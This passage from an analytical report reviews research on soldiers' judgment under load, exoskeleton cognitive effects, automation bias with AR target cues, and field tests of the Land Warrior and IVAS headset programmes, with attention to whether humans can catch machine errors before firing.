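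Results varied widely between individuals. Some did as well with the exoskeleton as without it, although the group as a whole rated their workload higher with it. Participants had only three days with the device, including a day of fitting and training, and practice may matter. In *An outdoor dual-task study on cognitive-motor interference during exoskeleton-assisted walking*, people did worse on a mental task when walking in a powered exoskeleton than when walking without one, but they improved between the first trial and the third. They also found walking in it much more mentally demanding, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, where values above about 0.14 usually count as large.

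Exoskeleton wearers say they have to think about walking. One participant in *Sensemaking, adaptation and agency in human-exoskeleton synchrony* said, "I've got the robot around me, it takes a bit more thinking about it." A soldier who is thinking about walking has less attention for deciding whether a figure in the distance is armed.

### Heavy loads and the ability to hold back

Soldiers already carry heavy loads, and researchers have tested whether the loads weaken response inhibition, the ability to hold back a prepared action. They usually give people a go/no-go task, which involves responding to one signal as fast as possible and ignoring another. When most signals require a response, responding becomes a habit, and the rare exceptions show whether the person can still stop.

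Eddy, Hasselquist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Load Carriage and Physical Fatigue on Cognitive Performance*, used a military version of the task. Ten US soldiers walked on a treadmill for two hours, with a 40 kg load on some days and without it on others. They carried a mock rifle and had to press a button on it when they heard an AK-47, which represented an enemy, but do nothing when they heard an M4, the American rifle. They wrongly pressed the button for 19 percent of the M4 sounds with the load, compared with 9.7 percent without it. The difference was largest about an hour in, at roughly 1.4 standard deviations.

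In a field study of soldiers on two one-hour marches in one day, *Assessing the Impact of Clothing and Individual Equipment (CIE)*, Giles, Hancock and colleagues (2019) compared three outfits weighing about 9, 47 and 51 kg. In the first five minutes, soldiers wrongly responded to 12 percent of the no-go sounds in the lightest outfit and 19 percent in the heaviest. By the end of the second march, the rates had risen to 19 and 39 percent. Soldiers also responded faster on the second march and were more inclined to respond at all.

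For a soldier holding a weapon, the prepared action is firing. If a helmet display wrongly marks a target, the soldier overrides it by not firing, which takes the same kind of restraint. A display that is nearly always right would also make firing habitual, much as the frequent "go" signals did in the laboratory. These studies did not test that combination, but a tired soldier with a heavy pack seems a poor choice for the last check on a machine's errors.

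The evidence is mixed. Giles and colleagues also ran a mock urban battle, in which heavier equipment affected soldiers' mobility but not their lethality or decision making. *Effect of locomotor demands on cognitive processing* reports that a pack weighing 40 percent of body weight did not change reaction times, and that accuracy differed by only about 2 percent across conditions. Exertion alone may not weaken inhibition either. *Cognitive Inhibition and the Interaction between Physical Load and Information Presentation Modality* (2016) reports that the level of exertion made no significant difference when 24 very fit young men had to stop a response while running.

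Discomfort may be part of the explanation. In *Cognitive performance of military men and women during prolonged load carriage*, Armstrong, Smith and colleagues tested 22 British soldiers on three-hour marches with loads of 21 to 43 kg. Accuracy fell with heavier loads on a visual go/no-go task but not on an auditory one. Some soldiers found it painful to lift their heads towards the screen, and only seven of the 22 finished all four marches. In the study by Giles and colleagues, the error rate at the end of the day was 28 percent in the 47 kg outfit and 39 percent in the 51 kg one, a large difference for 4 kg of extra weight. Bulk and fit may therefore matter as well as mass. If so, an exoskeleton could reduce the load on a soldier and still worsen performance by adding more straps.

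Nobody tested restraint in the patrol trial, and the load studies also can't show whether an exoskeleton affects it. Eddy and colleagues found that a load mainly affected restraint and had little effect on spotting visual targets, whereas Bequette's participants were slower at spotting lights.

### Could an exoskeleton protect judgment?

If heavy loads weaken restraint, an exoskeleton that makes them easier to carry might help soldiers hold fire. *Current State, Needs, and Opportunities for Wearable Robots in Military Medical Rehabilitation* similarly argues that exoskeletons may reduce mental fatigue and so preserve the ability to think. The best direct evidence is *Impact of a passive upper-body exoskeleton on muscular activity and precision*, a randomised trial of overhead work. People made 65 percent fewer errors on a mental task with the exoskeleton, and the advantage was clearest once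 they were tired. But that exoskeleton was passive, supporting the arms without a motor and never starting a movement. The trial therefore supports reducing physical strain but did not test the effects of machine-initiated action.

Powered devices save only a modest amount of effort. An and colleagues found that their hip exoskeleton cut energy use by 9.75 percent on level ground and 7.20 percent uphill, with no saving downhill. They compared the powered device with the same device switched off, so these figures leave out the energy needed to carry its 4.3 kg.

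A field trial in November 2025 had similar results. *Evaluation of the Hypershell X Exoskeleton in a Mountain Military Environment*, from the military mountain warfare centre MWCOE, describes tests on 20 Slovenian and German mountain soldiers in full combat gear with a 20 kg load. They marched 2.5 km with a climb of 300 metres, crossed obstacles, dragged a casualty and threw grenades, once with the exoskeleton and once without. The exoskeleton reduced their physical effort, mostly by a small amount, and helped most with walking. Soldiers complained of discomfort in the lower back, waist and knees, and the battery caused problems. The organisers measured oxygen use, heart rate, blood lactate and task times, but not attention or judgment.

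Even a larger reduction in physical effort might not restore restraint. In the second hour of the experiment by Eddy and colleagues, soldiers who walked downhill recovered physically, but their performance on the go/no-go task did not show the same pattern. With only ten soldiers, this is weak evidence against the assumption that less effort means better judgment.

### When wearer and machine both adapt

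Wearers adjust to exoskeletons whether or not anyone intends it. In a study by Wu and colleagues, participants' push-off was weaker whenever the boot skipped a push, which suggests they had let their own ankles do less. *Identifying the Key Biomechanical Features of Movement Adaptation during Exoskeleton-Assisted Locomotion* (2026) shows that the pushes matter most. Wearing an ankle exoskeleton that applied no torque changed people's walking slightly, while active assistance drastically altered how their joints worked together.

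To study how wearer and exoskeleton adapt to each other, the Army Research Laboratory recruited 20 people, including a handful of soldiers, to walk for about an hour with and without help from the ExoBoot. Sensors recorded their movements, muscles and brain activity. The laboratory eventually wants to feed such signals into the boot's controls so that it can respond to the wearer's condition. J. Cortney Bradford, a scientist at the laboratory, said that human and machine "must rapidly adapt to each other" to perform well as a team.

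An exoskeleton that adapts to its wearer could be easier to use but harder to oversee. F-16 pilots can agree to an automatic recovery in advance because they know what it will do. A soldier whose boot keeps changing its behaviour in response to their muscles knows less about what they are agreeing to. The boot might also feel more like part of the body, but that sense of agency is a poor guide to actual control. This hardly matters for a push at the ankle, but it would matter a great deal if equipment that helps a soldier aim adapted in the same way.

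### The missing trial

No wearer in the exoskeleton trials described here was asked to veto a machine action with serious consequences. The trials measured walking, effort, reaction time, mental arithmetic and wearers' opinions of the device. As recently as June 2026, *Measurement of Cognitive and Kinematic Adaptation in Exoskeleton-Assisted Locomotion* warned that physical measures alone leave a gap in what researchers know about wearers' cognitive load. Even measuring cognitive load would not directly test a wearer's decision to veto.

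Researchers could easily close part of the gap by adding exoskeletons to an existing experiment. In *Cognitive, Psychophysiological, and Perceptual Responses to a Repeated Military-Specific Load Carriage*, Vine, Runswick and colleagues (2023) had 12 civilian men do a shoot/don't-shoot task while they carried 25 kg through three marches of about 65 minutes. Researchers could repeat this with no exoskeleton, an unpowered one, a working one and one that sometimes makes mistakes. Comparing the unpowered device with the working one would separate the effect of the device's pushes from the effect of wearing its frame.

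Such a trial would still test wearers' judgments about targets rather than about the machine. Testing their judgments about the machine would require giving them a good reason to refuse a push, such as when it would carry them over a line they must not cross, and a way to refuse it. The ExoBoot gives wearers no direct control over each push, so they can resist a push they disagree with only after it has begun.

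## Do people notice when a headset points them to the wrong target?

Mostly they don't. In the experiment that tested this most directly, people wore an augmented-reality (AR) headset, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view of the real world. An arrow in the headset sometimes pointed to the wrong object, and people then made the wrong choice 87 percent of the time. Unlike an exoskeleton, the headset applies no force that the wearer has to resist, so the last of the four conditions, being able to stop or reverse the machine's action, is easy to meet. Wearers can ignore the arrow, but it is hard for them to know when they should.

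The evidence is more mixed than that figure suggests. In a US Army experiment, soldiers deciding whether to shoot made about as many errors with yellow boxes around people as without them. This is compatible with the arrow result, mainly because the Army's boxes marked people without classifying them, while the arrow indicated which object to choose.

### Why a cue saves time

Target cueing means marking on a display where the machine thinks a target is. The mark, or cue, can be a box, an arrow or a highlighted spot on a map. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, explain its benefit with a standard model of visual search, in which a person inspects objects one at a time and stops on finding the target. Without a cue, the average time is:

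search time = a + nT/2

- n is the number of objects that are not the target.
- T is the time it takes to inspect one object and reject it.
- a is the time it takes to confirm that an object really is the target and to respond.

The formula divides by two because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half the objects. With a perfect cue, they inspect only one object, so the time falls to a + T.

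An earlier experiment by the same group, with 32 objects around a room, gave values of about 4.6 seconds for a and 0.33 seconds for T. An unaided search should therefore take 4.6 + (32 × 0.33)/2, or about 9.9 seconds, and a cued search should take 4.6 + 0.33, or about 4.9 seconds. In this model, the cued search time does not depend on the number of objects, so a cue saves more time in a more crowded scene. With 48 objects and the same values, an unaided search would take 12.5 seconds and a cued search would still take 4.9.

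Real searches are often more efficient than this. A red object among green ones stands out at once, and people use colour and size to skip unlikely candidates. The model works best when the target resembles its surroundings, as a camouflaged soldier does.

In the formula, all the time a cue saves comes from not looking at the alternatives. An unaided searcher in the 32-object room has looked at about 16 objects before choosing one, while a cued searcher may have looked at only one. The cue does not shorten the confirmation step included in *a*, when the person judges the target, but someone who trusts the cue can save more time by skipping that step.

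Doubting a cue takes longer than accepting it. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) explains that a person has to inspect every object to establish that the target is absent, which takes a + nT. In the 32-object room, that is about 15 seconds, compared with five to accept the cue.

### Helmet display or handheld display?

The psychologists Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens did much of the early military research. Wickens is also one of Warden's co-authors. According to Warden's dissertation, their experiments in the late 1990s had people search a simulated landscape for ordinary targets, which a helmet display sometimes cued. A nuclear weapon, a rarer and more important target, could also appear, but the display never cued it. The cues helped people find the ordinary targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear weapon.

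In attentional tunnelling, people focus on what a display marks and miss other things. Unlike following a wrong cue, this can happen when the cue is right. A soldier can correctly shoot the man the display has marked and fail to see a second, unmarked man with a grenade.

In 2001 Yeh and Wickens published an experiment in which soldiers received cues that were right 85 percent of the time. As Warden and colleagues summarise it, the cues appeared either as an arrow in a helmet display or on a handheld display. The helmet arrow helped more when it was right, but did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target. Soldiers using it also detected fewer of the high-priority threats that had no cue.

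A soldier using a handheld display has to look down, read a position and then find the same place in the terrain. This is slow, but it may be useful, because the soldier has to examine the terrain to use the cue. A headset arrow that appears attached to the target removes the need to do this.

In *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, Yeh, Wickens and colleagues (2001) compared the two displays again, first with less precise cues and then with more clutter. Participants detected and identified targets hidden in the terrain and reported their direction while monitoring a task on the display. Cues still improved detection overall, which supports using them even when conditions are not ideal.

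These experiments are old and used simulated terrain. They are still useful because they combined a helmet display with unreliable cues, in one case with soldiers, which later studies rarely did. Wickens also worked on the later experiments by Warden's group, so agreement between the two sets is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected laboratories would be.

### An arrow that pointed to a look-alike

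Warden and colleagues seated each of 56 psychology students in front of 48 objects spread in a half-circle over the floor, tables and shelves. Each object was made of five coloured toy blocks, and many looked alike. Before every search, the headset showed a picture of the target for five seconds. The student then looked for the target and selected it with a button.

Students made 12 searches without a cue and 12 with each of three cues:

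- An arrow pointed towards the target however the student's head turned, and became a circle once the student was looking at it.
- A small map showed the room from above, with the target marked.
- A picture of the target stayed on the display, but gave no location.

The cues were always right for half the students and wrong in two of every 12 searches (17 percent) for the other half. In those searches, the target was missing from the room, and the arrow pointed to a similar object in its place that differed in features such as colour and shape. Students were supposed to select a blue practice block to indicate that the target was not there. The instructions warned the students who received wrong cues, partly in capital letters, that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

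The arrow was by far the most helpful cue. It cut search time by about ten seconds compared with no cue, whereas the picture made people slower than they were without help. All three cues raised accuracy above the 65 percent that students managed alone. The picture looks much better once the searches with wrong cues are separated out:

| Correct choices in the group with unreliable cues | Cue right | Cue wrong |
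|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture | 80% | 43% |

The map did about as badly as the arrow when it was wrong.

One of these figures needs checking because the paper contradicts itself. It gives the picture's accuracy as 43 percent, then gives 57 percent as the rate at which students correctly chose the practice block. The 57 percent is almost certainly the error rate, since the two figures add up to 100 and a later passage puts the picture's error rate at about 60 percent. Across all three cues, students overrode the machine in 23 percent of the searches with a wrong cue, which is the average of 13, 13 and 43.

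When the arrow pointed to the target, students chose that object 89 percent of the time. When it pointed to a look-alike, they made an error 87 percent of the time, presumably almost always by choosing the look-alike. They therefore accepted the arrow about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Although they were looking straight at the object, their judgment added very little to the machine's.

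Some students had doubts. Students responded more slowly on average when a cue was wrong, even with the arrow. Those who rejected a wrong arrow took about 41 seconds, compared with about 11 for those who followed it. The search model predicts that rejecting the arrow takes longer, because the student then has to look through the rest of the room.

These students nominally met all four conditions for judging a machine's action. They saw the arrow, could take 41 seconds, could compare the object in front of them with the picture they had studied, and could override the arrow by pressing a button. Evidently, an operator can have the opportunity to judge and still not do it. The weakest condition was probably independent evidence, since the students had only their memory of some coloured blocks.

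### How far to trust the comparison

The arrow and the picture were wrong in different ways. In the searches counted as wrong for the picture, it still showed the true target, and nothing on the display pointed to the look-alike. The 43 percent therefore measures how often students realised that no object in the room matched the picture. The picture is a better example of evidence to check an object against than of bad advice from a machine.

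The 13 percent figure also has no proper baseline. Warden and colleagues attribute most of the errors students made with the arrow to automation bias, because students made far fewer errors when they searched without a cue. But noticing that a look-alike has replaced a missing target may be harder than an ordinary search, and the paper doesn't separately report how often students without a cue mistook a look-alike for the target. Some of the 87 percent would probably have made the same mistake without the arrow.

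Each figure for a wrong cue also rests on only about 56 searches, from 28 students with two wrong cues each. But the difference between the arrow and the picture is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Soldiers might do better than students because they have known for years what an enemy tank looks like and don't have to remember it from a five-second glimpse. Warden and colleagues acknowledge this, but military experts told them that confusing a relevant object with an irrelevant one on the ground is a major concern for forward observers, who direct fire onto targets. An observer looking for one particular truck among several similar ones has a task much like the students'.

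### What the overall score hides

Suppose an army had to choose between the arrow and the picture, and its evaluators reported only overall accuracy. If r is the share of cues that are right, then:

overall accuracy = r × accuracy when right + (1 − r) × accuracy when wrong

At the experiment's reliability of 83 percent, the arrow scores 0.83 × 89 + 0.17 × 13, or about 76 percent. The picture scores 0.83 × 80 + 0.17 × 43, or about 74 percent. Both scores are higher than the 65 percent achieved without aid, and the arrow is also much faster, so the evaluators would recommend it.

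| Share of cues that are right | Arrow: overall accuracy | Picture: overall accuracy | Machine errors per 100 searches | Caught with arrow | Caught with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 65% | 40 | 5.2 | 17.2 |
| 77% | 72% | 71% | 23 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| 83% | 76% | 74% | 17 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| 95% | 85% | 78% | 5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The two cues give equal overall accuracy at a reliability of about 77 percent, and the small gap in the table at that point comes from rounding. The picture gives better overall accuracy below that point, and the arrow does above it. The misprint matters because if accuracy with the picture on wrong cues really were 57 percent, the break-even point would be 83 percent, and the two cues would have tied in this experiment.

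Arrow users catch fewer than a third as many machine errors as picture users at every level of reliability. At 83 percent reliability, wrong cues lead to about 15 errors per 100 searches for arrow users and about 10 for picture users. Arrow users make up for this by making fewer errors when the cue is right, which may be a sensible tradeoff in a warehouse. With a weapon, an error after a wrong cue can mean shooting the wrong person, while an error after a right cue may only mean losing a target.

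Accuracy on right cues and on wrong cues probably changes with reliability, but all these calculations assume that it stays fixed. Warden and colleagues note that people depend less on automation as it becomes less reliable, although they adjust imperfectly. If users checked an unreliable arrow more carefully, they would do better with it at 60 percent reliability than the table suggests. Highly reliable cues are more worrying, because users of a cue that is right 99 percent of the time get very little practice in rejecting it.

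The more automation helps when it is right, the more harm it does when it is wrong. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

### A later test with less tunnelling

Warden's dissertation examined the same concerns in three further experiments, on a desktop display, in an AR headset and in virtual reality. Participants searched for a routine target with cues that were correct either 100 or 83 percent of the time. Sometimes a less expected object also appeared, always without a cue, and the instructions told participants to give it priority.

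In the headset experiment, 33 people searched a virtual scene about 157 degrees wide. When a cue marked the wrong object, the true target was about five metres away in the same scene. People made errors in 51 percent of searches with a wrong cue, compared with 3 percent when the cue was right and 25 percent when they had no cue. This supports the earlier finding that wrong cues mislead people, though here they recovered about half the time.

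The best cue was a line from the centre of the view to the target. When this cue was wrong in the headset, it did not produce a significantly greater share of errors than weaker cues did, a result that does not support the lumberjack effect. Whether a highly effective cue causes more errors when it is wrong may therefore depend on the task, for instance on how closely the wrong object resembles the right one.

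Warden also found no clear evidence of attentional tunnelling. People missed the high-priority object about 65 percent of the time in the headset, and nearly as often when the routine target had no cue. Errors were slightly more common with a cue in all three experiments, but the difference was not significant even when Warden combined the data from all 119 people. The margin of error ran from one percentage point fewer misses with a cue to ten points more, so a moderate effect is still possible. High-priority objects appeared in only about a sixth of searches, which made such an effect hard to detect.

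Warden suggests that the headset's narrow display may have made people defer to the cues. The display covered 43 degrees of a scene more than three times as wide, so people couldn't see anything outside it until they turned their heads. With an AR display, people can still see real buildings beyond its edge, but a soldier viewing the world through a camera image would have the same problem as the people in the study.

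### Soldiers deciding whether to shoot

The best evidence against a harmful effect comes from *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), a study by the US Army and university researchers. Forty male soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets that simulated an AR display. Each guarded a checkpoint while another soldier walked towards it, with about ten civilians in view. The guard had to use the camouflage pattern to decide whether the approaching soldier was friendly or an enemy, then either shoot him or let him pass. The guard also had to report any civilian who appeared in a window.

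The experimenters blended the two camouflage patterns so that some soldiers were easy to classify and others almost impossible. Every participant did the task under three conditions, with people marked by yellow boxes, marked by a soft yellow glow, or not marked.

Neither kind of mark changed the overall rate of wrong decisions. The marks did not make soldiers look at the approaching figure any sooner. Soldiers reported 87.5 percent of the civilians in the windows overall, and the marks made no notable difference, so there was little sign of tunnelling. If anything, soldiers decided slightly later with boxes, when the figure was 25 metres away on average, compared with 27.7 metres without marks.

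The participants still misjudged 31 percent of friendly soldiers as enemies and 15 percent of enemies as friendly. Many of these errors came from the nearly even blends, on which they did no better than chance. The errors were the participants' own, because the machine had not indicated whether a target was a friend or an enemy.

The main difference from the arrow experiment is that the Army's boxes marked people without labelling them friend or enemy, so soldiers had no machine classification to wrongly accept. The participants also knew that the marks were unreliable. Each civilian had a one-in-three chance of being marked, so three or four of them usually had a box at any moment. The experimenters told the soldiers to ignore these boxes, which in effect meant not treating a box as a reason to shoot.

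The task also gave the marks little chance to help or harm, because the approaching soldier could appear in only four places and people usually looked at him within a second. The civilians in the windows also had only four possible positions, moved constantly and appeared in about 80 percent of trials. Missing one of them differs from missing a single armed man after hours of looking at empty windows. Most of these limitations are acknowledged in the study.

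The result is still useful for designers. A display that marks people without classifying them leaves the soldier to decide who is a threat, and in this experiment the marks did not add to the soldiers' errors. The helmet display in the example of the soldier at dusk, however, boxes only figures that match its pattern for an armed person, so the box is already a classification, even without a label. The Army experiment doesn't show what soldiers would do if such a box were wrong.

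### False marks are worse than missing marks

A machine can mark something that isn't a target or fail to mark something that is. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) compared these two errors in a study of 140 students and online workers. Participants clicked on tanks in pictures of grassland while a system marked objects with tank icons. The system also marked some houses for one group and left some tanks unmarked for the other. In both groups, the share of correct marks ranged from 25 to 100 percent.

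False marks hurt performance far more than missing marks did. People who saw false marks were more than four times as likely to miss tanks as those with missing marks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Even a small proportion of false marks made people miss more tanks than they did with no marks, whereas missing marks never made them perform worse than they did unaided. False marks did the most harm at long range, where people were least able to check for themselves.

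People who saw more false marks spent less time on each scene and clicked on more of the wrongly marked houses, although one might expect false alarms to teach people to distrust a system. Monfort and colleagues think that the clutter overwhelmed them and they partly gave up. People with missing marks searched for longer and reported more mental effort.

The design may exaggerate the difference. When only a quarter of the marks were correct, the false-mark group had nine real tanks to find, while the missing-mark group had 36. People tend to overlook rare targets, so the scarcity of tanks, rather than the marks, may have caused some of the extra misses. Scarcity would not explain why people clicked on marked houses.

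People with false marks performed much worse, but their trust ratings hardly differed from the other group's. Soldiers' opinions of a headset, which field tests collect, may therefore be a poor measure of how often it misleads them.

This matters for any system that lets soldiers adjust its sensitivity. Missing an enemy can be fatal, so a soldier might sensibly turn the sensitivity up and accept more false marks. These results suggest that raising it beyond some point would make the soldier find fewer real enemies, and the soldier might not notice. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting the adjustment or training people in its effects.

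### Can a display make people check?

Warden recommends giving users some information about a cue's reliability, and the Army study cites earlier work in which showing an algorithm's confidence reduced tunnelling. But people often misread graphics that represent probability. A designer could make the soft glow fainter to show low confidence, but soldiers found the glow more frustrating than having no marks, and those who found it most frustrating made more errors with it. The Army researchers now suggest leaving the box as it is and putting a separate confidence indicator beside it.

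A general warning is unlikely to be enough. The students in the arrow experiment already knew that the cues could be wrong, but they had no sign of which ones were. A confidence display can provide that sign only if the machine's confidence drops when it makes a mistake. If it classifies a farmer's tool as a rifle with high confidence, the display will make the error more persuasive.

For that reason, it matters whether experimenters script the errors or use those of a real system. In *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*, Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues (2024) tested cues produced by machine learning and found that its imperfections harmed people's searches. Other recent papers address related problems. *Uncertain Pointer* (2026) develops ways for an AR display to indicate uncertainty about which of several objects is the target. *On the Go with AR* (2025) varies the amount of virtual material on the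 display and examines attention to virtual and physical targets. *Scene Awareness While Using Multiple Navigation Aids in AR Search* (2025), partly funded by the US Army Research Office, examines how much people notice of their surroundings while using several aids at once.

Adding a second cue of the same kind does not seem to help people catch errors. Warden tested pairs in which one cue gave the target's general direction and the other its exact position. People searched faster with the pairs, but across the three experiments they made slightly more errors with pairs than with single cues when the system was wrong. Both cues came from the same system and pointed to the same wrong object.

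A more promising combination is a location cue that leads people to the object quickly and a picture to check it against. Warden's headset experiment included this pairing. When the cues were always right, people took only about a quarter of a second longer with the guiding line and a picture (3.1 seconds) than with the line alone (2.9 seconds), and they made errors about 1.5 percent of the time with either. However, Warden left picture cues out of the analysis of wrong cues, so the dissertation does not show whether the picture made people better at rejecting a false target. People might ignore the picture and follow the line.

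A reference picture also helps only when the operator is looking for something specific, such as a known vehicle. It cannot show a soldier whether an unknown figure is about to surrender.

Designers can also limit what the machine marks. Monfort and colleagues suggest that if a system is not reliable enough at long range, it should mark only nearby targets, so that soldiers can concentrate on searching the distance themselves. The marks would then cover only objects that soldiers can check with their own eyes. Armies may find this hard to accept, because soldiers most want help with distant targets and few commanders would willingly give up the time a cue can save in a firefight. NUILab, the research group behind the Warden experiments, reports that a guiding line saved 7.47 seconds when people searched all around them for several targets.

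## What have soldier headset programmes shown in field tests?

In 2022 a US infantry company did better on its missions with its existing equipment than with the Army's new augmented-reality headset. Most of the soldiers reported symptoms such as dizziness or headaches, and some complained that they could not see well enough to tell friend from foe. In the laboratory, by contrast, people followed a wrong arrow even though they could see the objects clearly.

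The Army has been trying since the 1990s to design an infantry soldier's helmet, rifle sight, radio and computer as one system. A battalion took the first version, Land Warrior, to Iraq in fiscal year 2007. The headset in the 2022 test was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). Three firms are now working on its successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC).

### What researchers expected in 1997

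The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997), published a decade before Land Warrior went to Iraq, examines how a helmet display might affect a soldier's awareness. It distinguishes global from local awareness. Global awareness means knowing where you are on the map, where other units are and what headquarters wants. Local awareness covers the immediate surroundings, such as the shape of the ground, an enemy nearby or the identity of the person in your sights.

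The Council expected satellite navigation and a map in front of the eye to improve global awareness greatly. But attention is limited, so they could also reduce local awareness. A soldier searching the display for information might miss the slight sounds of an enemy creeping up. Combat stress would make this worse, because people under stress concentrate on whatever is most prominent and tend to decide before they have considered all the evidence. The Council doubted that any design could remove the danger completely. It suggested, among other things, giving the display to only some members of a team so that the others could watch their surroundings.

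It also warned that automating a soldier's tasks could leave the soldier out of the loop in the psychologists' sense.

The Council's advice on testing is at least as useful as its predictions. It thought that counts of kills and losses were too coarse for comparing designs, since soldiers can make up for a poor display by working harder. Soldiers' ratings of their own awareness are more fundamentally flawed, because people cannot report what they have failed to notice. The Council therefore recommended measuring awareness directly. In one method, researchers freeze a simulation at a random moment, blank the displays, ask the soldier what is happening and compare the answers with the facts. The Council also wanted tests to include surprises, such as sneak attacks and enemies in unexpected places.

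### Land Warrior helped leaders more than their soldiers

The Army sent Land Warrior to Iraq with the 4th Battalion, 9th Infantry, before finishing the system's initial operational test. The main public assessment is *Land Warrior*, by the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the Pentagon's tests of equipment under realistic conditions.

Soldiers wore protective clothing and a helmet with a display, and carried a computer, a radio, navigation tools and a laser rangefinder. The system automatically shared the positions of friendly troops, which leaders could follow on a map. Nothing in DOT&E's description suggests that the system picked out enemies or recommended targets.

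Land Warrior improved the battalion's performance, especially at night, when soldiers on foot moved faster and more accurately. Platoon leaders and those above them gained a better picture of the situation, but squad leaders and those below them found only limited improvement. This is roughly what the Council had predicted for global awareness. A platoon leader has to keep track of several squads that may be out of sight, while a squad leader can often see the whole squad by looking round.

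The finding does not confirm the other half of the prediction. DOT&E reported that junior soldiers gained little local awareness, but it did not report that they lost any. It published no measurements of gains or losses, and its assessment describes no comparison with a similar unit that lacked the equipment.

Soldiers did not rely on Land Warrior once they met the enemy, when fighting at close quarters, or when riding in their armoured vehicles. DOT&E gives no reason, but the faults it lists may explain why. The system often froze and needed restarting, it was heavy and bulky, and it lost its satellite signal inside buildings. The battery ran hot and lasted between 8 and 16 hours.

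This is good for human control in one respect, because soldiers fell back on their own senses when deciding whether to shoot. But we can't infer from people ignoring a machine in a fight whether they would resist its mistakes if it worked well.

The Army withdrew future funding for Land Warrior in December 2006, four months before DOT&E sent Congress its report on the deployment. DOT&E recommended that, if funding was restored, the helmet display should combine near-live video, maps, aiming points and pictures of wanted people. Much of that idea was later incorporated into IVAS.

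### What IVAS put in front of the eye

In November 2018 the Army signed an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $22 billion over ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026), the headset was originally based on the HoloLens, which Microsoft already sold commercially. The Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers.

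The system included a see-through display on the helmet, a computer worn on the body, a radio and three batteries. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, which covers the 2022 tests, describes its main functions:

- Thermal and low-light cameras let the soldier see in the dark.
- A compass and mapping software helped with navigation, and the radio passed data between soldiers in the same company.
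- A wireless link brought the picture from a thermal sight on the rifle into the headset, so a soldier could aim without putting an eye to the sight.

These functions delivered information automatically, but none of them classified people as enemies, so IVAS is less advanced than the helmet display in the example of the soldier at dusk. Still, soldiers could view a target through the IVAS cameras and screen, so any weakness in that equipment could affect the evidence they used to decide whether to shoot.

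Problems appeared well before the main demonstration. The Army tested one version in October and November 2020, and in December the Pentagon allowed it to buy up to 10,000 headsets of the next version, provided it fixed the faults. A test in April 2021 included a 48-hour company mission. DOT&E left the details of the headset's effectiveness out of its public report for that year and put them in a restricted edition, which assessed, among other things, whether units using the 2020 version could distinguish enemy from friendly forces.

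After more tests that year, the Army postponed the main demonstration from September 2021 to May and June 2022 to allow time for corrections. Engineers had worked on the display's picture before a trial in March 2022, but the improvement varied between headsets, and soldiers were no more satisfied than before with their ability to detect and recognise enemies.

### Two missions with the headset and one without

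In the 2022 demonstration at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, by day and by night, with each set of equipment. They shot individually from fixed positions on the first range, moved and fired in pairs on the second, and moved and fired as a squad on the third.

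The soldiers' existing equipment was also fairly advanced. It included two types of night-vision device and Nett Warrior, a small device that shows a map and the positions of friendly troops. The test therefore compared two ways of delivering information to soldiers. The company accomplished its missions more successfully with its existing, simpler equipment than with IVAS. On the range for pairs, soldiers wearing IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them.

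DOT&E's public account does not include the size of these differences or any comparison for the other two ranges. Readers therefore cannot tell whether soldiers wearing IVAS lost one hit in 50 or one in three, or whether the headset made any difference when they stood still.

More than half the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom. DOT&E lists disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headaches, motion sickness, nausea, neck strain and tunnel vision. "Tunnel vision" here means a physical complaint of a narrowed view rather than attentional tunnelling, though the two would be hard to separate in a field test that records only complaints.

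Soldiers also disliked the headset's performance in low light, its limited peripheral vision and its poor reliability. They found it hard to shoot while wearing it and said they could not tell friend from foe. The Independent quoted one user as saying, "The devices would have gotten us killed," because the headset's glow was visible from hundreds of metres away.

These complaints matter for human control. The soldier at dusk gets independent evidence mainly from what they can see without the machine's help, such as the figure's hands, a uniform, or a comrade standing off to one side. A headset that narrows the view and shows a poor picture in low light weakens that evidence even if it never gives advice. Nausea and headaches may also make the remaining evidence harder to use, although the demonstration did not test this.

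### How much the demonstration proves

The comparison is weak because it rests on only three missions, just one of them with current equipment. Different weather, a different opposing force or different luck on that mission could have changed the result. The soldiers also presumably knew their existing equipment much better than the headset, so practice might have closed some of the gap, though it would not have widened the headset's field of view.

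Officials drew milder conclusions than the soldiers did. Federal Times' *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022) reports that Nickolas Guertin, the testing office's director, urged the Army to "prioritize improvements" before it issued the headset more widely, but did not call the device a failure. An Army general, Christopher Schneider, said the programme had succeeded on most of the Army's criteria, while The Independent cited a report that the headset had failed in four of six events. Both statements could be true, because a headset can meet most criteria and still fail the few that matter most in combat.

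A year later DOT&E said it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was operationally effective, because the headsets in the demonstration did not represent the version the Army would finally produce. The demonstration therefore does not prove that every headset of this kind will make soldiers perform worse, but the Army also had no operational evidence that its headset improved their performance.

The programme relied heavily on soldiers' opinions. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) describes user acceptance as a core measure, which officials tracked with surveys. The Inspector General found that the Army had never set a minimum level of acceptance, and warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use. Soldiers can easily report in a survey that a helmet hurts, but they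 are much less likely to report that a display misleads them, as the experiment with false tank marks showed.

### Why the Army stored nearly 10,000 headsets

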